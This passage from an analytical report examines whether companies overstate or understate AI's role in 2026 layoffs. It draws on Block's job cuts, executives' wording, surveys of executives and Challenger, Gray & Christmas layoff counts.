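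Block was less forthcoming in the formal part of the filing. Under the item on restructuring costs, it said the cut was meant to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". It mentioned AI only further down, among the risks that could upset its forecasts. Block "furnished" Dorsey's letter as an exhibit and did not "file" it, which exempts the letter from one kind of legal liability.

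The difference probably reflects cautious lawyers rather than an attempt to tell two audiences different things, since both texts went out in one document. It matters mainly for counting how often companies blame AI, because someone who read only the restructuring item would record that Block had not mentioned it.

### Overhiring as the rival explanation

Bloomberg's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) appeared on 1 March, within days of the cuts. The main charge was that Block had hired too many people and was now using AI as a more flattering explanation for correcting that mistake.

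Block had reasons to cut jobs besides AI. It grew from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, according to *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming 'AI Innovation'* (Small, 2026). Its shares had fallen 40% since early 2025, which gave management a reason to cut costs. The Decoder pointed out that Block had run duplicate structures for years and had capped its headcount before any push into AI.

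Malik (2026) compared Block's filings with those of PayPal and Adyen and saw a company "in desperate need of a course correction." His most vivid example was a company party in September 2025 that cost $68.1 million. The party suggests loose spending, but its cost was small compared with the $800 million to $900 million a year that Block expected to save from the February cut.

Aaron Zamost, a former head of communications at Block, pointed out that the company had shrunk its policy team and eliminated diversity and inclusion roles. He thought this looked like "standard prioritization and cost management", as quoted in Futurism's *Block Bloat*. This is a more telling objection than the headcount figures, because Dorsey's argument was about tools that let small teams build products faster, which does little to explain why a company would want fewer people working on policy.

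Dorsey conceded to his critics in a post on X that Block had overhired during the pandemic, partly because it had built separate organizations for Square and Cash App. But he said he had corrected this in 2024, and that blaming overhiring alone "misses all the complexity" of a company that had since expanded into lending and banking.

Ahuja told the skeptics to "look at the data". Block made about $500,000 of gross profit per employee in 2019, and the figure stayed roughly the same while the company grew to around 13,000 people. It then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. It would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets.

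The first part of her argument has some force, because gross profit per employee should have fallen if the thousands of new employees had contributed nothing. But a payments company that triples in size might hope for that figure to rise, not stay flat, because its software can serve more customers without a matching increase in staff.

The second part is much weaker evidence, because the 2026 figure depends mainly on the layoffs. Block forecast a gross profit of $12.2 billion for the year, which is $1.22 million per person with 10,000 employees and just over $2 million with 6,000. About four fifths of the expected increase comes from having fewer employees. The figure would rise just as much if the people who left had been surplus all along.

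On its earnings call, Block gave one direct measure of AI's effect, reporting that each engineer was shipping over 40% more production code than in September. Ahuja also told Estrada that a model for assessing lending risk, which once took a full quarter to build, now took a fraction of that time.

The measured 40% gain in code output is large, but it isn't enough to make up for a cut the size of Block's. Even on the generous assumption that 40% more code means 40% more useful work, five engineers could do what seven did before, so a company could cut 29% of its engineers without losing output. To cut 40%, each remaining person would have to do 67% more. Block was cutting over 40% of its whole staff, many of whom do not write code, and it expected gross profit to grow by 18%.

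Expectations about future AI may explain some of the gap, and surplus staff may explain the rest. Dorsey told shareholders that the tools' capabilities were "compounding faster every week", which is a reason to cut jobs for what AI will do as well as for what it does now.

Dorsey's description of how Block chose the number does not show how much of the cut was due to AI and how much to overstaffing. He and other leaders tried new AI models over the holidays at the end of 2025, then asked how few people Block would need to keep its services running, satisfy regulators and meet its growth commitments, according to *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026). An overstaffed company that asks this will find it can manage with fewer people, whether or not it uses AI. To isolate AI's effect, Block would have had to estimate its staffing needs both with and without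 the new tools, and Dorsey described only the estimate with them.

He also said the leaders had kept some extra staff in case they had made mistakes, "which we did". None of the seven employees Business Insider interviewed could explain precisely how the new arrangement would work, according to Josh Bersin's *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (2026).

The cut was probably driven partly by AI and partly by anticipation and overhiring, though nobody outside the company can measure how much those last two contributed. Calling the cut pure AI washing ignores the gain in engineering output. Dorsey's letter to shareholders has the opposite fault because it explains the cut without mentioning overhiring, which he acknowledged only in a separate post.

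### What Block said before and after

Dorsey had not always blamed AI. When Block cut 931 jobs in March 2025, he told staff that the company was not "replacing folks with AI", according to Benzinga. He attributed 391 of the cuts to strategy, 460 to performance and 80 to removing managers.

By then, Block had been using goose, its own AI agent for writing code and automating tasks, for about six months. The denial could still be true, because a company can use a tool without cutting jobs because of it. Dorsey says the models became much more capable toward the end of 2025, and the rise in code per engineer since September is consistent with that. A skeptic would answer that AI had simply become a more attractive explanation in the meantime.

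Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the weeks before the announcement. On 7 February 2026, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that up to 10% of Block's staff could lose their jobs through annual performance reviews. Nineteen days later the figure was over 40%. Ahuja called the change a "two-year journey" and "not an overnight decision", whereas Dorsey said it took three weeks to go from having the idea to carrying it out. Both can be right if Block spent two years adopting AI and three weeks deciding what to do about its staff. But then the decision rested on a very recent impression of what the tools could do.

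In August, Dorsey said Block was developing and shipping products faster with little more than half its former staff, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026). In November, Block reported that third-quarter gross profit had risen 22% from a year earlier and raised its forecast for 2026 to $12.63 billion. These results count against the idea that Block had cut people it needed. They don't settle the argument about what caused the cuts, because a company that sheds surplus staff should also keep growing.

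On 4 November, the day after those results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. The cuts affected customer operations, risk operations and the teams that produce learning material. Business Insider saw the internal message, and Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* quotes it. Block wrote of "using better tools to handle routine tasks" so that employees could focus on more complex work, and did not specifically mention AI.

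Block's November statement came closer to describing the replacement of workers with AI than anything in Dorsey's February letter. The letter described a new way of running a company but gave few details about whose work the tools would do. In November Block named the departments and the kind of task, but called the technology "better tools". The company was still willing to discuss AI in general. Three weeks before the November statement, Ahuja had told Rogelberg (2026), for *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, that AI agents had begun to appear in organization charts.

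The November message is a better example for Munster than Jassy's denial, because Block described something very like AI taking over work without using the word. The example is still limited, since "better tools" may include ordinary software, Block declined to comment, and the wording comes from a single message that most people know only through press reports. It also shows that an executive's general candor is a poor guide to the next announcement. Block had been the most open company about AI in February but was among the vaguest in November.

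### From "AI-native" to "not being replaced"

By August 2026, according to Axios, executives who had once boasted about how many workers AI could replace were generally distinguishing between AI that changes work and AI that replaces workers.

Its three main examples of the new wording differ in what they rule out. Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, said the 4,800 roles the company had eliminated in July were "not being replaced by AI". That leaves open the possibility that Microsoft cut the jobs to shift money to AI, in which it invests heavily. Jack Conte, chief executive of Patreon, a service through which fans pay artists and writers, said his 20% job cut was not based on a belief that AI could replace humans. That also rules out cuts made in the expectation that AI will do the work later. Kruti Patel Goyal, chief executive of the online marketplace Etsy, went furthest, saying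 the company's 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI".

Coleman added that AI was changing how work gets done at the company, Conte that it had "fundamentally transformed" how Patreon operates, and Goyal that it was changing the skills Etsy needed.

Goyal's addition weakens her denial. Suppose Harrow, the invented freight company, dismissed 50 analysts who had never worked with AI and hired 50 who had. Its headcount would not change, and AI would not have taken over the analysts' work. But the first 50 would have kept their jobs if AI had not come along, so the cuts would be AI-driven by the definition used here. If Etsy chose whom to dismiss partly by the skills it now needs, some of its 220 cuts would be AI-driven too. Her statement would then be accurate only in the narrow sense that AI had not replaced anyone.

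Etsy told Axios how it chose this wording, which companies seldom do. A spokesperson said the company wanted to "acknowledge those two truths", that it was not cutting jobs to replace people and that it needed new skills as AI became expected. They added that leaders had to be specific "if you don't want to be perceived as just one of the many".

This is direct evidence that Etsy weighed how to talk about AI before it announced layoffs, but it doesn't show that Etsy hid anything. If the spokesperson is right, Etsy was trying not to mislead people into thinking either that AI had taken the jobs or that AI had nothing to do with the company's plans. The "one of the many" remark suggests that Etsy didn't want to look like yet another company blaming AI. An employer worried about accusations of AI washing has a reason to play down AI that is separate from Munster's concern about morale.

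Communications advisers suggested motives closer to his. Axios said executives were caught between investors who want proof that AI spending is paying off and employees who don't want to hear that their leaders are thinking of replacing them. Its first piece of advice, based on conversations with such advisers, was to tell staff about AI and changing roles long before any layoffs. Jassy had done this at Amazon in his June 2025 email.

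Another piece of advice was not to celebrate AI when announcing layoffs. Andy Challenger, who had earlier said that some companies wanted no press about AI cuts, warned that being known for "working hard to replace employees with software" could taint a company. Axios said such a message might put off prospective employees in particular.

The advisers also recommended giving every audience the same explanation, because town hall messages leak and staff follow earnings calls. Catherine Donnelly, an analyst at Gartner, said employees can handle complexity but struggle with "a narrative that doesn't add up". If executives follow this advice, comparing what they tell staff with what they tell investors will reveal little.

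It is less certain than Axios suggested that executives changed how they talked about AI job cuts during 2026. Its older, bolder examples came from Salesforce, Coinbase and the payments company Klarna, and its newer, more careful ones from Etsy, Patreon and Microsoft, so the contrast may only reflect differences between the companies. Some denials also predate 2026, since Dorsey issued one in March 2025 and Jassy another that October. While some executives were distancing themselves from AI, employers overall cited it more often than any other reason for job cuts in July, for the fifth month in a row. The clearest change within one company was at Block, which first denied that AI was behind its job cuts, then attributed cuts to it, and then went quiet.

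Some executives also had reason to regret earlier claims about AI. Klarna announced in 2024 that an AI assistant did as much work as 700 full-time customer service agents. The following year it began recruiting people for customer service again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs, as Bussewitz recounted. In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations.

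An executive who has seen such reversals might avoid saying that AI has replaced people, because the claim may turn out to be untrue. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this caution from the reluctance Munster described. Nobody knows how common these reversals are. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that companies don't always publicize them, particularly if shareholders had liked the original cuts.

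### The softer tone of AI leaders

AI company leaders also made less alarming statements about jobs. Altman said later in 2026 that he and his team had been right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its impact on white-collar work, according to Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric*. Amodei said falling AI costs could create new demand for workers during a productivity boom.

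One explanation is that the executives changed their minds because the job losses had not arrived. Altman's remark supports this, since he admitted being wrong about something that had already happened. The explanation also fits his February comment about AI washing and the view of Anthropic's own head of economics, who saw no material effect on unemployment.

Axios pointed instead to the timing. People had grown more hostile to AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic were rumored to be preparing to go public. A company in that position has good reason to avoid being known for threatening people's jobs, whatever its chief executive believes.

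The hostility could plausibly have had this effect, but the share offerings are a weaker explanation for the shift from warnings to reassurance because they could encourage either. Investors may pay more for a company whose product can do the work of millions of office employees, which could give executives a reason to keep warning about job losses. Steve Dowling, a podcast host who discusses corporate communication, told Axios that AI executives' statements are "part fundraising".

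Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, thought AI executives had misjudged the effect on jobs because they were "so close to it" that they lost perspective. He did not accept that all the jobs would disappear. But Pincus isn't a neutral judge of their forecasts, because he has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Altman wrote a blurb for the book Pincus was promoting.

Amodei changed his position less than Altman, who conceded an error. Amodei added a more hopeful possibility, that new demand for workers could appear, to a warning he had repeated as recently as January. That remark is as noncommittal as the one he made in Davos about unemployment. Both can be true, for example if some people lose their jobs years before the new demand reaches them.

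## What executives say in private and in anonymous surveys

Executives have less reason to hide or exaggerate AI's role in job cuts when outsiders can't connect their answers to their companies. So they should attribute more cuts to AI in private than in public if under-attribution is common, and fewer if AI washing is common. Suppose Harrow, the invented freight company, tells the press that AI played no part in its 1,000 job cuts, but its finance chief tells a researcher that AI played a part in 900 of them. If Munster is right, we should see gaps like that.

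Executives who answer anonymously have no reason to fear bad press, but they can still misjudge why their own company shrank. Survey averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If half of all companies concealed 500 AI-driven cuts each and the other half falsely blamed AI for 500 each, the private and public totals would match even though every company had misled the public.

### What reporters heard behind closed doors

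Chief executives at a dinner in New York debated how to talk about possible job cuts in relation to AI. One said, "I'd rather focus on AI than falling demand", because that makes a company seem forward-looking. Brady (2026) described the conversation in *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI?* on 12 January, eleven days before Munster's post.

The guest preferred AI washing, or at least stressing AI over a less flattering reason. Brady's own conclusion also contradicts Munster's belief that executives kept quiet out of concern for their remaining employees. She thought leaders linked job cuts to AI partly to push those employees to learn the technology.

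This is weak evidence because it comes from one unnamed guest, who described a preference, not something their company had done. Another guest said it was "too early to quantify" AI's effect, but that AI already influenced how they thought about hiring and firing. That is closer to Munster's view because it suggests AI can affect a decision before anyone has a result to announce.

Other reporters have heard executives say more about automation in private than in public. The chief executives who spoke to Axios in May 2025 were holding back on hiring because of AI, but few wanted to admit it. Kevin Roose of the New York Times made a similar claim after the Davos meeting of January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. Many bosses wanted machines to replace their workers, he wrote, but "they'll never admit it in public," according to Truthdig's *Executives at Davos Are Eager for Automation*.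 A commentator in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) called Roose's article a "remarkable report" on how billionaires and their powerful friends discussed an automated near future.

Roose's account shows that the suspicion behind Munster's post predates the current technology. But Roose was reporting what bosses wanted in 2019, which is weak evidence of why a particular company cut jobs in 2026.

The accounts are compatible because Roose and Axios described plans, while the guests in New York were discussing how to explain cuts. An executive can keep quiet about a plan to automate and still prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales when layoffs come.

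### Nine in ten executives report no effect so far

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey, which covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The team collected answers between November 2025 and January 2026, starting just after Amazon announced its first round of cuts and ending in the month of its second. They worked with the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank, Macquarie University in Australia and the Atlanta Fed, part of the US central bank.

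Executives were surveyed on how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had affected their company's number of employees over the past three years, with five possible answers ranging from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%. More than 90% chose no effect. The share was 95% in Germany, 89% in both the United States and Britain, and 81% in Australia.

To estimate the average change, the researchers counted each small change as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%. The result was almost zero across the four countries, with falls of 0.09% in the United States and 0.14% in Britain.

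Executives seem to have little reason to hide AI-driven cuts from this survey. Atlanta Fed staff verify the identities of US respondents, so the answers aren't anonymous to the people running it, but the published results don't name any company. The executives aren't paid to take part. They have answered questions about sales and staffing for years, and their forecasts track what later happens at their companies.

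The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because the answer depends on which job cuts an executive counts. If Harrow's finance chief counted only the 300 clerks whose work an AI system now does, the answer would be a 3% fall, a small effect. Including the route planners and the jobs cut to pay for computing power would make it 9%, a large one. And an executive who had cut jobs only to pay for AI might reasonably answer that adopting AI had changed nothing.

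Ma (2026) wrote in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that some of the US public companies he and his colleagues studied had laid off staff to free up capital before investing in AI. The survey is therefore good evidence against widespread, hidden replacement of workers by AI, but weaker evidence against layoffs that fund AI investment, the explanation that best fits Amazon.

### Half a million expected job losses

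*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second survey, which asked US finance chiefs for figures. It received 603 responses between 11 November and 16 December 2025 from a panel that Duke University runs with the Atlanta and Richmond Feds. Another 145 financial executives answered a supplementary survey that ended in mid-January.

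One open-ended question was about roles or responsibilities that AI had replaced or would replace. Half the executives wrote that there were none, 6% were unsure, and 44% described some. Most of the 44% had little replacement in mind. Their companies reported that AI reduced employment by an average of 0.14% in 2025 and expected a reduction of 0.55% in 2026. For a company with 1,000 employees, that is one or two jobs in the first year and five or six in the next. Fortune (2026) wrote that the 44% "plan on some AI-related job cuts", which goes further than their answers, because AI can take over a responsibility without anyone losing a job.

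After weighting the answers to represent the US economy, Baslandze and colleagues found essentially no effect on employment in 2025 and an expected fall of about 0.4%, or 502,000 jobs, in 2026. Fortune compared the 502,000 with the 55,000 cuts that employers publicly attributed to AI in 2025 and called it a ninefold increase.

The comparison is between a 2026 forecast of the net change in employment, which includes jobs that companies never fill, and a 2025 count of announced layoffs. So although it seems to support Munster, it doesn't show that executives privately acknowledged nine times as many cuts as they did in public. When asked about 2025, the finance chiefs put the net effect at about zero, which is no higher than the public figure for that year.

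However, the survey is too imprecise to confirm the 55,000 figure. Its 95% confidence interval for 2026 runs from 78,000 to 925,000 lost jobs. If the estimate for 2025 is about as uncertain, the real number of AI-driven cuts that year could have been several times 55,000 without the survey detecting it.

The survey of finance chiefs can test the bolder claim that AI drove at least half of the about 1.17 million job cuts employers announced in 2025. Half would be 585,000 jobs, or nearly 0.5% of the roughly 125 million that Fortune used in its calculation. The finance chiefs would probably have reported a fall of that size, unless they were thinking only of AI replacing workers or AI had led other companies to hire as many people.

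The agreement between these surveys is reassuring, but they are not fully independent. The Atlanta Fed helped run both, and its economist Brent Meyer worked on both papers.

### What changed by August 2026

Both surveys closed before Block's announcement in February and the many AI-attributed cuts that followed. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) is more recent but covers only New York and northern New Jersey. In August, 61% of service firms there used AI, up from 40% a year before. Of the firms using AI, 4% had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, compared with 1% in 2025. No manufacturer reported such layoffs.

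AI affected hiring more than layoffs. About 15% of the service firms using AI had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13% had hired more.

The rise from 1% to 4% may be real, but the same figure was 10% in 2024, as Briefly's *You're much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI* noted. AI layoffs probably didn't fall by 90% in a year and then quadruple. In a regional survey, a few firms can move a percentage this small.

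The New York Fed's August 2025 survey also suggests that companies overestimate what they will do. Among service firms using AI, 13% planned layoffs because of it within six months, and 23% expected to hire fewer people. A year later, 4% reported such layoffs and 15% reported hiring fewer people. However, the plans covered the months to about February 2026 and the later reports covered the months after that, so some firms may have carried out their plans in the first period and had nothing to report in the second.

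### Surveys that found far more

*Harvard Business Review* published a very different result on 29 January, six days after Munster's post. In *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) concluded that companies were cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon be able to do. According to Intelligibberish (2026), a website that criticizes AI washing, the December 2025 survey covered 1,006 executives around the world, 60% of whom had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI.

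A second number from the survey, 2%, has been reported in several ways. Intelligibberish first wrote that only 2% of the *cuts* followed from actual results with AI. A month later, its *Companies Are Blaming AI for Layoffs. The Numbers Tell a Different Story* (2026) gave the figure as 2% of executives in one sentence and 2% of companies that had cut jobs in another. Of the 1,006 executives surveyed, 2% is about 20 people. Of the roughly 600 whose companies had cut jobs, it is about 12. If the figure is a share of the cuts, they could come from any number of companies. All the versions suggest that few cuts followed proven results, but none is safe to quote as a precise finding.

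The *Harvard Business Review* survey's 60% is hard to reconcile with the finding that nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment. Wording explains part of the difference. An executive who cut jobs because of what AI might do next year could truthfully say that adopting AI had not yet changed anything. But Baslandze and colleagues asked finance chiefs how much AI had changed their companies' total employment, and the average answer was about zero. If most American companies had made noticeable cuts in anticipation of AI, that average should have been clearly negative. The executives in the *Harvard Business Review* survey therefore probably came from companies more involved with AI than most, or counted very small reductions.

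In December 2025, the job-application company Resume.org surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers for *The Great Turnover* (2026). Asked how their companies explained layoffs or slower hiring, 59% said their companies emphasized AI because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints, the trade publication HR Dive reported. Only 17% said this described their company exactly, and the other 42% said "somewhat".

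In the same survey, only 9% of the managers said AI had completely replaced certain roles, and 45% said it had made little or no difference to staffing. Taken at face value, the answers together suggest that companies point to AI to avoid talking about money, which is close to the reverse of what Munster alleged.

Resume.org's survey is too weak to settle the matter, though. The company found its respondents through Pollfish, an online polling service, and nobody called their employers to verify their identities. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of participants in paid online surveys of specific groups were impostors. The share in this survey may be far lower, but even a modest number could distort the result. If a question offers two answers that mean yes and two that mean no, people who click at random will produce about 50% agreement.

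Even genuine hiring managers may not know why their company chose its wording, since senior executives and communications staff usually decide that. The question also suggested a motive, and respondents only had to agree with it. Someone whose company had mentioned both AI and costs could fairly answer "somewhat" without meaning that the company had deceived anyone.

Resume.org's results also differ between surveys. In *6 in 10 Companies Plan To Lay Off Employees in 2026* (2025), which reports a September survey, 55% of companies making or planning layoffs cited economic uncertainty, the most common reason, and 35% cited AI adoption. In December, AI was the most common reason, at 44%, ahead of restructuring and budget constraints. The September respondents were "business leaders", not hiring managers, which may explain some of the change.

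A better-known employer survey supports the same conclusion as Resume.org's, though less directly. The staffing company ManpowerGroup asked employers about their plans for early 2026 and concluded that weak demand, economic difficulties and a lack of suitable skills were causing more job losses than AI was, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI isn’t the reason you got laid off (or not hired)*. ManpowerGroup makes money by placing human workers, so it has some interest in that conclusion.

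### Why the results differ

| Survey | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Effect of AI on staff numbers, past three years | Over 90% report none |
| Yotzov and colleagues, same survey | The same executives | Expected effect, next three years | Average fall of 0.7% |
| Baslandze and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | 748 US financial executives | Change in employment because of AI | None in 2025, a fall of 0.4% expected in 2026 |
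| New York Fed, August 2026 | Service firms using AI in one region | Layoffs because of AI, past six months | 4% |
| Davenport and Srinivasan, December 2025 | 1,006 executives worldwide | Cuts in anticipation of AI | 60% |
| *The Great Turnover*, December 2025 | 1,000 US hiring managers | Stressing AI over financial constraints | 59% |

Much of the disagreement arises because some figures cover job cuts AI has already caused and others cover cuts executives expect, and a headline that says executives "see" AI cutting jobs can refer to either. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 26% of executives expected AI to reduce their staff over the next three years, although hardly any had seen it do so. British executives had also become more pessimistic. In early 2025 they expected staff to fall by 0.8%, and by the winter they expected a fall of 1.4%. Fortune (2025) cited a World Economic Forum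 survey in which a higher share, 41% of companies, expected to shrink their workforce over five years because of AI.

Layoffs are also easy to confuse with reduced hiring. Yotzov and colleagues asked a group of British firms how they would achieve the job reductions they expected, and the answers implied that about two thirds would come from hiring fewer people. Companies don't have to announce or explain jobs they never advertise, so executives can report a larger effect in surveys than in public without hiding anything.

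Baslandze and colleagues also found that larger companies were more likely to report falls in employment because of AI, while smaller ones were more likely to report gains. The median company in their sample had 118 employees, and only 22% had 500 or more. Both research teams weighted their overall results by employment, so each company counted in proportion to its workforce. But these averages can't show what happened at Amazon, Microsoft or any other single employer, and Munster was writing about the top executives of companies like these.

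The surveys of verified executives deserve the most weight, but they support only the narrow conclusion that AI had changed total employment little at the typical company by the end of 2025. The New York Fed's survey is useful for following layoffs into 2026, though it covers a small region. The *Harvard Business Review* survey makes it plausible that anticipatory cuts are common among companies that use AI heavily, but its 60% figure is too high to apply to companies in general. Resume.org's 59% figure shows at most that some managers recognize AI washing at their own company.

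### Which way the gap runs

The private evidence on past layoffs does not show the gap Munster described. Finance chiefs reported no net effect from AI in a year when employers publicly attributed 55,000 job cuts to it. The guest in New York and Resume.org's hiring managers suggest that some companies exaggerate, but neither source is strong enough to show how many.

On hiring and expected job losses, the gap between what executives say in public and in private does match Munster's description. The executives who spoke to Axios in 2025 were privately holding back on hiring, and later surveys confirm that AI reduces hiring more often than it leads to layoffs. US executives also expected AI to cut employment at their companies by 1.2% over three years, while US employees who answered the same questions expected it to raise employment by about 0.5%. If executives are keeping something from their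 staff, it is more likely to be this forecast than the cause of past cuts. But 1.2% is a far smaller fall than Amodei has predicted, so most of them are not privately expecting the losses he described.

Some companies probably understate AI's role in job cuts publicly while others overstate it, and averages don't show how many do each. Laid-off workers' accounts don't show this either. *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) reports a survey in which many more workers suspected AI had played a role than had been told so by their employer, but their suspicion doesn't show what the employer knew.

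A stronger test would compare what each company tells researchers with what it says in public. The central banks could attempt this because they know which companies answer, and Yotzov and colleagues already match British answers to company accounts. Adding layoff announcements to that data would show whether the companies that privately report AI-driven cuts also cite AI when they announce them.

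## The reasons employers give in layoff counts and legal notices

The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes a monthly count of the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers attributed about a fifth of the cuts to AI. New York State asks about technology on the form that employers file before a mass layoff. More than 160 companies filed the form in roughly the first year after the state added the question, and none cited technology as a reason.

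The two records seem to contradict each other, but they cover different companies, and employers answer different questions in them.

### How Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts job cuts

The firm sells outplacement services, which employers buy to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Its totals go back to 1989, but it has tracked AI as a separate reason only since 2023. It uses layoff data collected by state labor departments, company announcements, press releases and news reports, according to the futures exchange operator CME Group (2026).

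Challenger, Gray & Christmas assigns each job cut a single reason. Its *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) lists 26 reasons, from AI to a cattle shortage, and their totals add up to exactly the 529,914 cuts announced that year. A company may cut jobs for several reasons at once, such as weak sales, too many managers and AI taking over some of the work, but each job is counted under only one.

The headings "restructuring" (73,649 cuts through August) and "cost-cutting" (35,873) describe what a company is doing, but not why. Together they account for 109,522 cuts, almost as many as the 116,175 attributed to AI. A company that wanted to leave AI out of its explanation would probably be counted under one of these headings rather than under "no reason provided", which had only 1,912 cuts.

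The firm counts job cuts when companies announce them. Announced cuts can include vacant positions, and companies may make the cuts much later or never (CME Group, 2025). If a reduction will take several years, the firm records the whole announced figure at once. In November 2026, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

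The firm can't count jobs that a company quietly decides not to fill. This is a serious gap because the surveys of executives found that AI reduced hiring more often than it led to layoffs.

### AI-attributed cuts month by month

Employers attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). They attributed 142,393 to it from January through November 2026, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

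| Period | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 5% |
| January 2026 | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | about 3,900 | 9% |
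| October | 43,994 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Three of the monthly figures for AI job cuts come from subtraction. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for June gives a total of 101,743 for the first half of the year, and subtracting February through June leaves 7,624 for January. The same method gives 5,226 for September and October combined. CFi.CN reported that November's figure was more than 16 times October's, so October had at most 1,312 and September at least 3,914. The totals for all job cuts in September and October come from Taborda's *US Job Cuts Rise in August* (2026), a page that also includes later updates.

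Articles in August and October both used the figure 112,713, the total through July. Human Resources Director dated the figure correctly in its 19 October article, but the total had passed 120,000 by the end of September.

The unusual number of government cuts in 2025 accounts for only part of the increase in AI's share from 2025 to 2026. Government employers announced 295,273 cuts in the first eight months of 2025, about a quarter of that year's total. Without them, AI's share in 2025 would have been 6%, still far below the 21% in 2026.

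The monthly figures mainly reflect when large companies announced layoffs and how they explained them. Employers attributed 142 cuts to AI in December 2025 and about 270 times as many in May 2026. By October, the number had fallen 97% from its May level. These swings are too large to reflect changes in what AI can do.

Munster's claim in January that executives avoid naming AI was a reasonable description of what employers had been saying that winter. In December, the latest full month when he wrote his post, employers attributed just 0.4% of announced cuts to AI. From March through May, however, AI was the most common reason they gave.

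### How one announcement can change a month

More than half of all AI-attributed job cuts in 2025 came in October, when Amazon announced its first 14,000 cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) recorded 31,039 AI-attributed cuts that month.

Amazon's October cuts were hard to classify because Galetti mentioned AI in a note to staff and a spokesperson then played it down. The monthly total does not show which reason the firm chose for the 14,000 cuts, but reclassifying them would change the 2025 AI total by about a quarter. If the firm counted them as AI cuts, leaving them out would lower the total to 40,836. If it did not, including them would raise the total to 68,836.

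Amazon announced its second round of about 16,000 cuts on 28 January 2026, but the AI total for the whole month was only 7,624, so it cannot include the full round. The round probably fell under restructuring, which had 20,044 cuts in January and would match the explanation in Galetti's January note.

If Munster was right that AI was the main reason for Amazon's 16,000 cuts, the January total for AI-related cuts is far too low. Including them would raise the total to 23,624 and AI's share of all cuts that month from 7% to 22%. The count can't show whether he was right, because the firm that compiles it relies on the explanation he disputed.

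February's AI-attributed total depended just as heavily on Block's cut of more than 4,000 jobs. If the firm recorded those jobs under AI that month, they made up at least 85% of the 4,680 cuts, leaving fewer than 700 for all other employers.

Procter & Gamble probably accounts for much of November's increase. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. CFi.CN reported that the company planned to make its cuts through automation. If the firm compiling the counts attributed them to AI, much of November's AI total is jobs that Procter & Gamble expects to cut by the end of 2030.

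The kinds of companies making AI-attributed cuts also changed in November. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts in total, so at least 14,043 of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI that month came from other industries. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that makers of consumer products and insurers were now "tying AI and automation to long-term plans", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). In May, by contrast, technology companies had announced 38,242 cuts, which could have included the large majority of that month's AI-attributed cuts.

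### What the firm counts as AI

The firm's AI category covers all three routes from AI to a job cut. In April, when AI led the list, Andy Challenger described reallocation, saying that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" (quoted in CME Group, 2026). In June he described both substitution and reallocation, saying that companies were automating roles and moving budgets toward new capabilities.

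Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for July gives two examples of how the firm chooses a category. In one, the payments company Visa announced a 7% reduction and attributed it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work. The firm listed these job cuts under AI, although Visa was describing a future change and did not say that AI had taken over the jobs.

Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, cut 12 nursing jobs in utilization review, which checks whether treatment is necessary, after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said AI software was replacing people, but hospital leaders called this "misleading". Datavant sells products that include AI, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so the firm counting layoffs recorded the 12 jobs as "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

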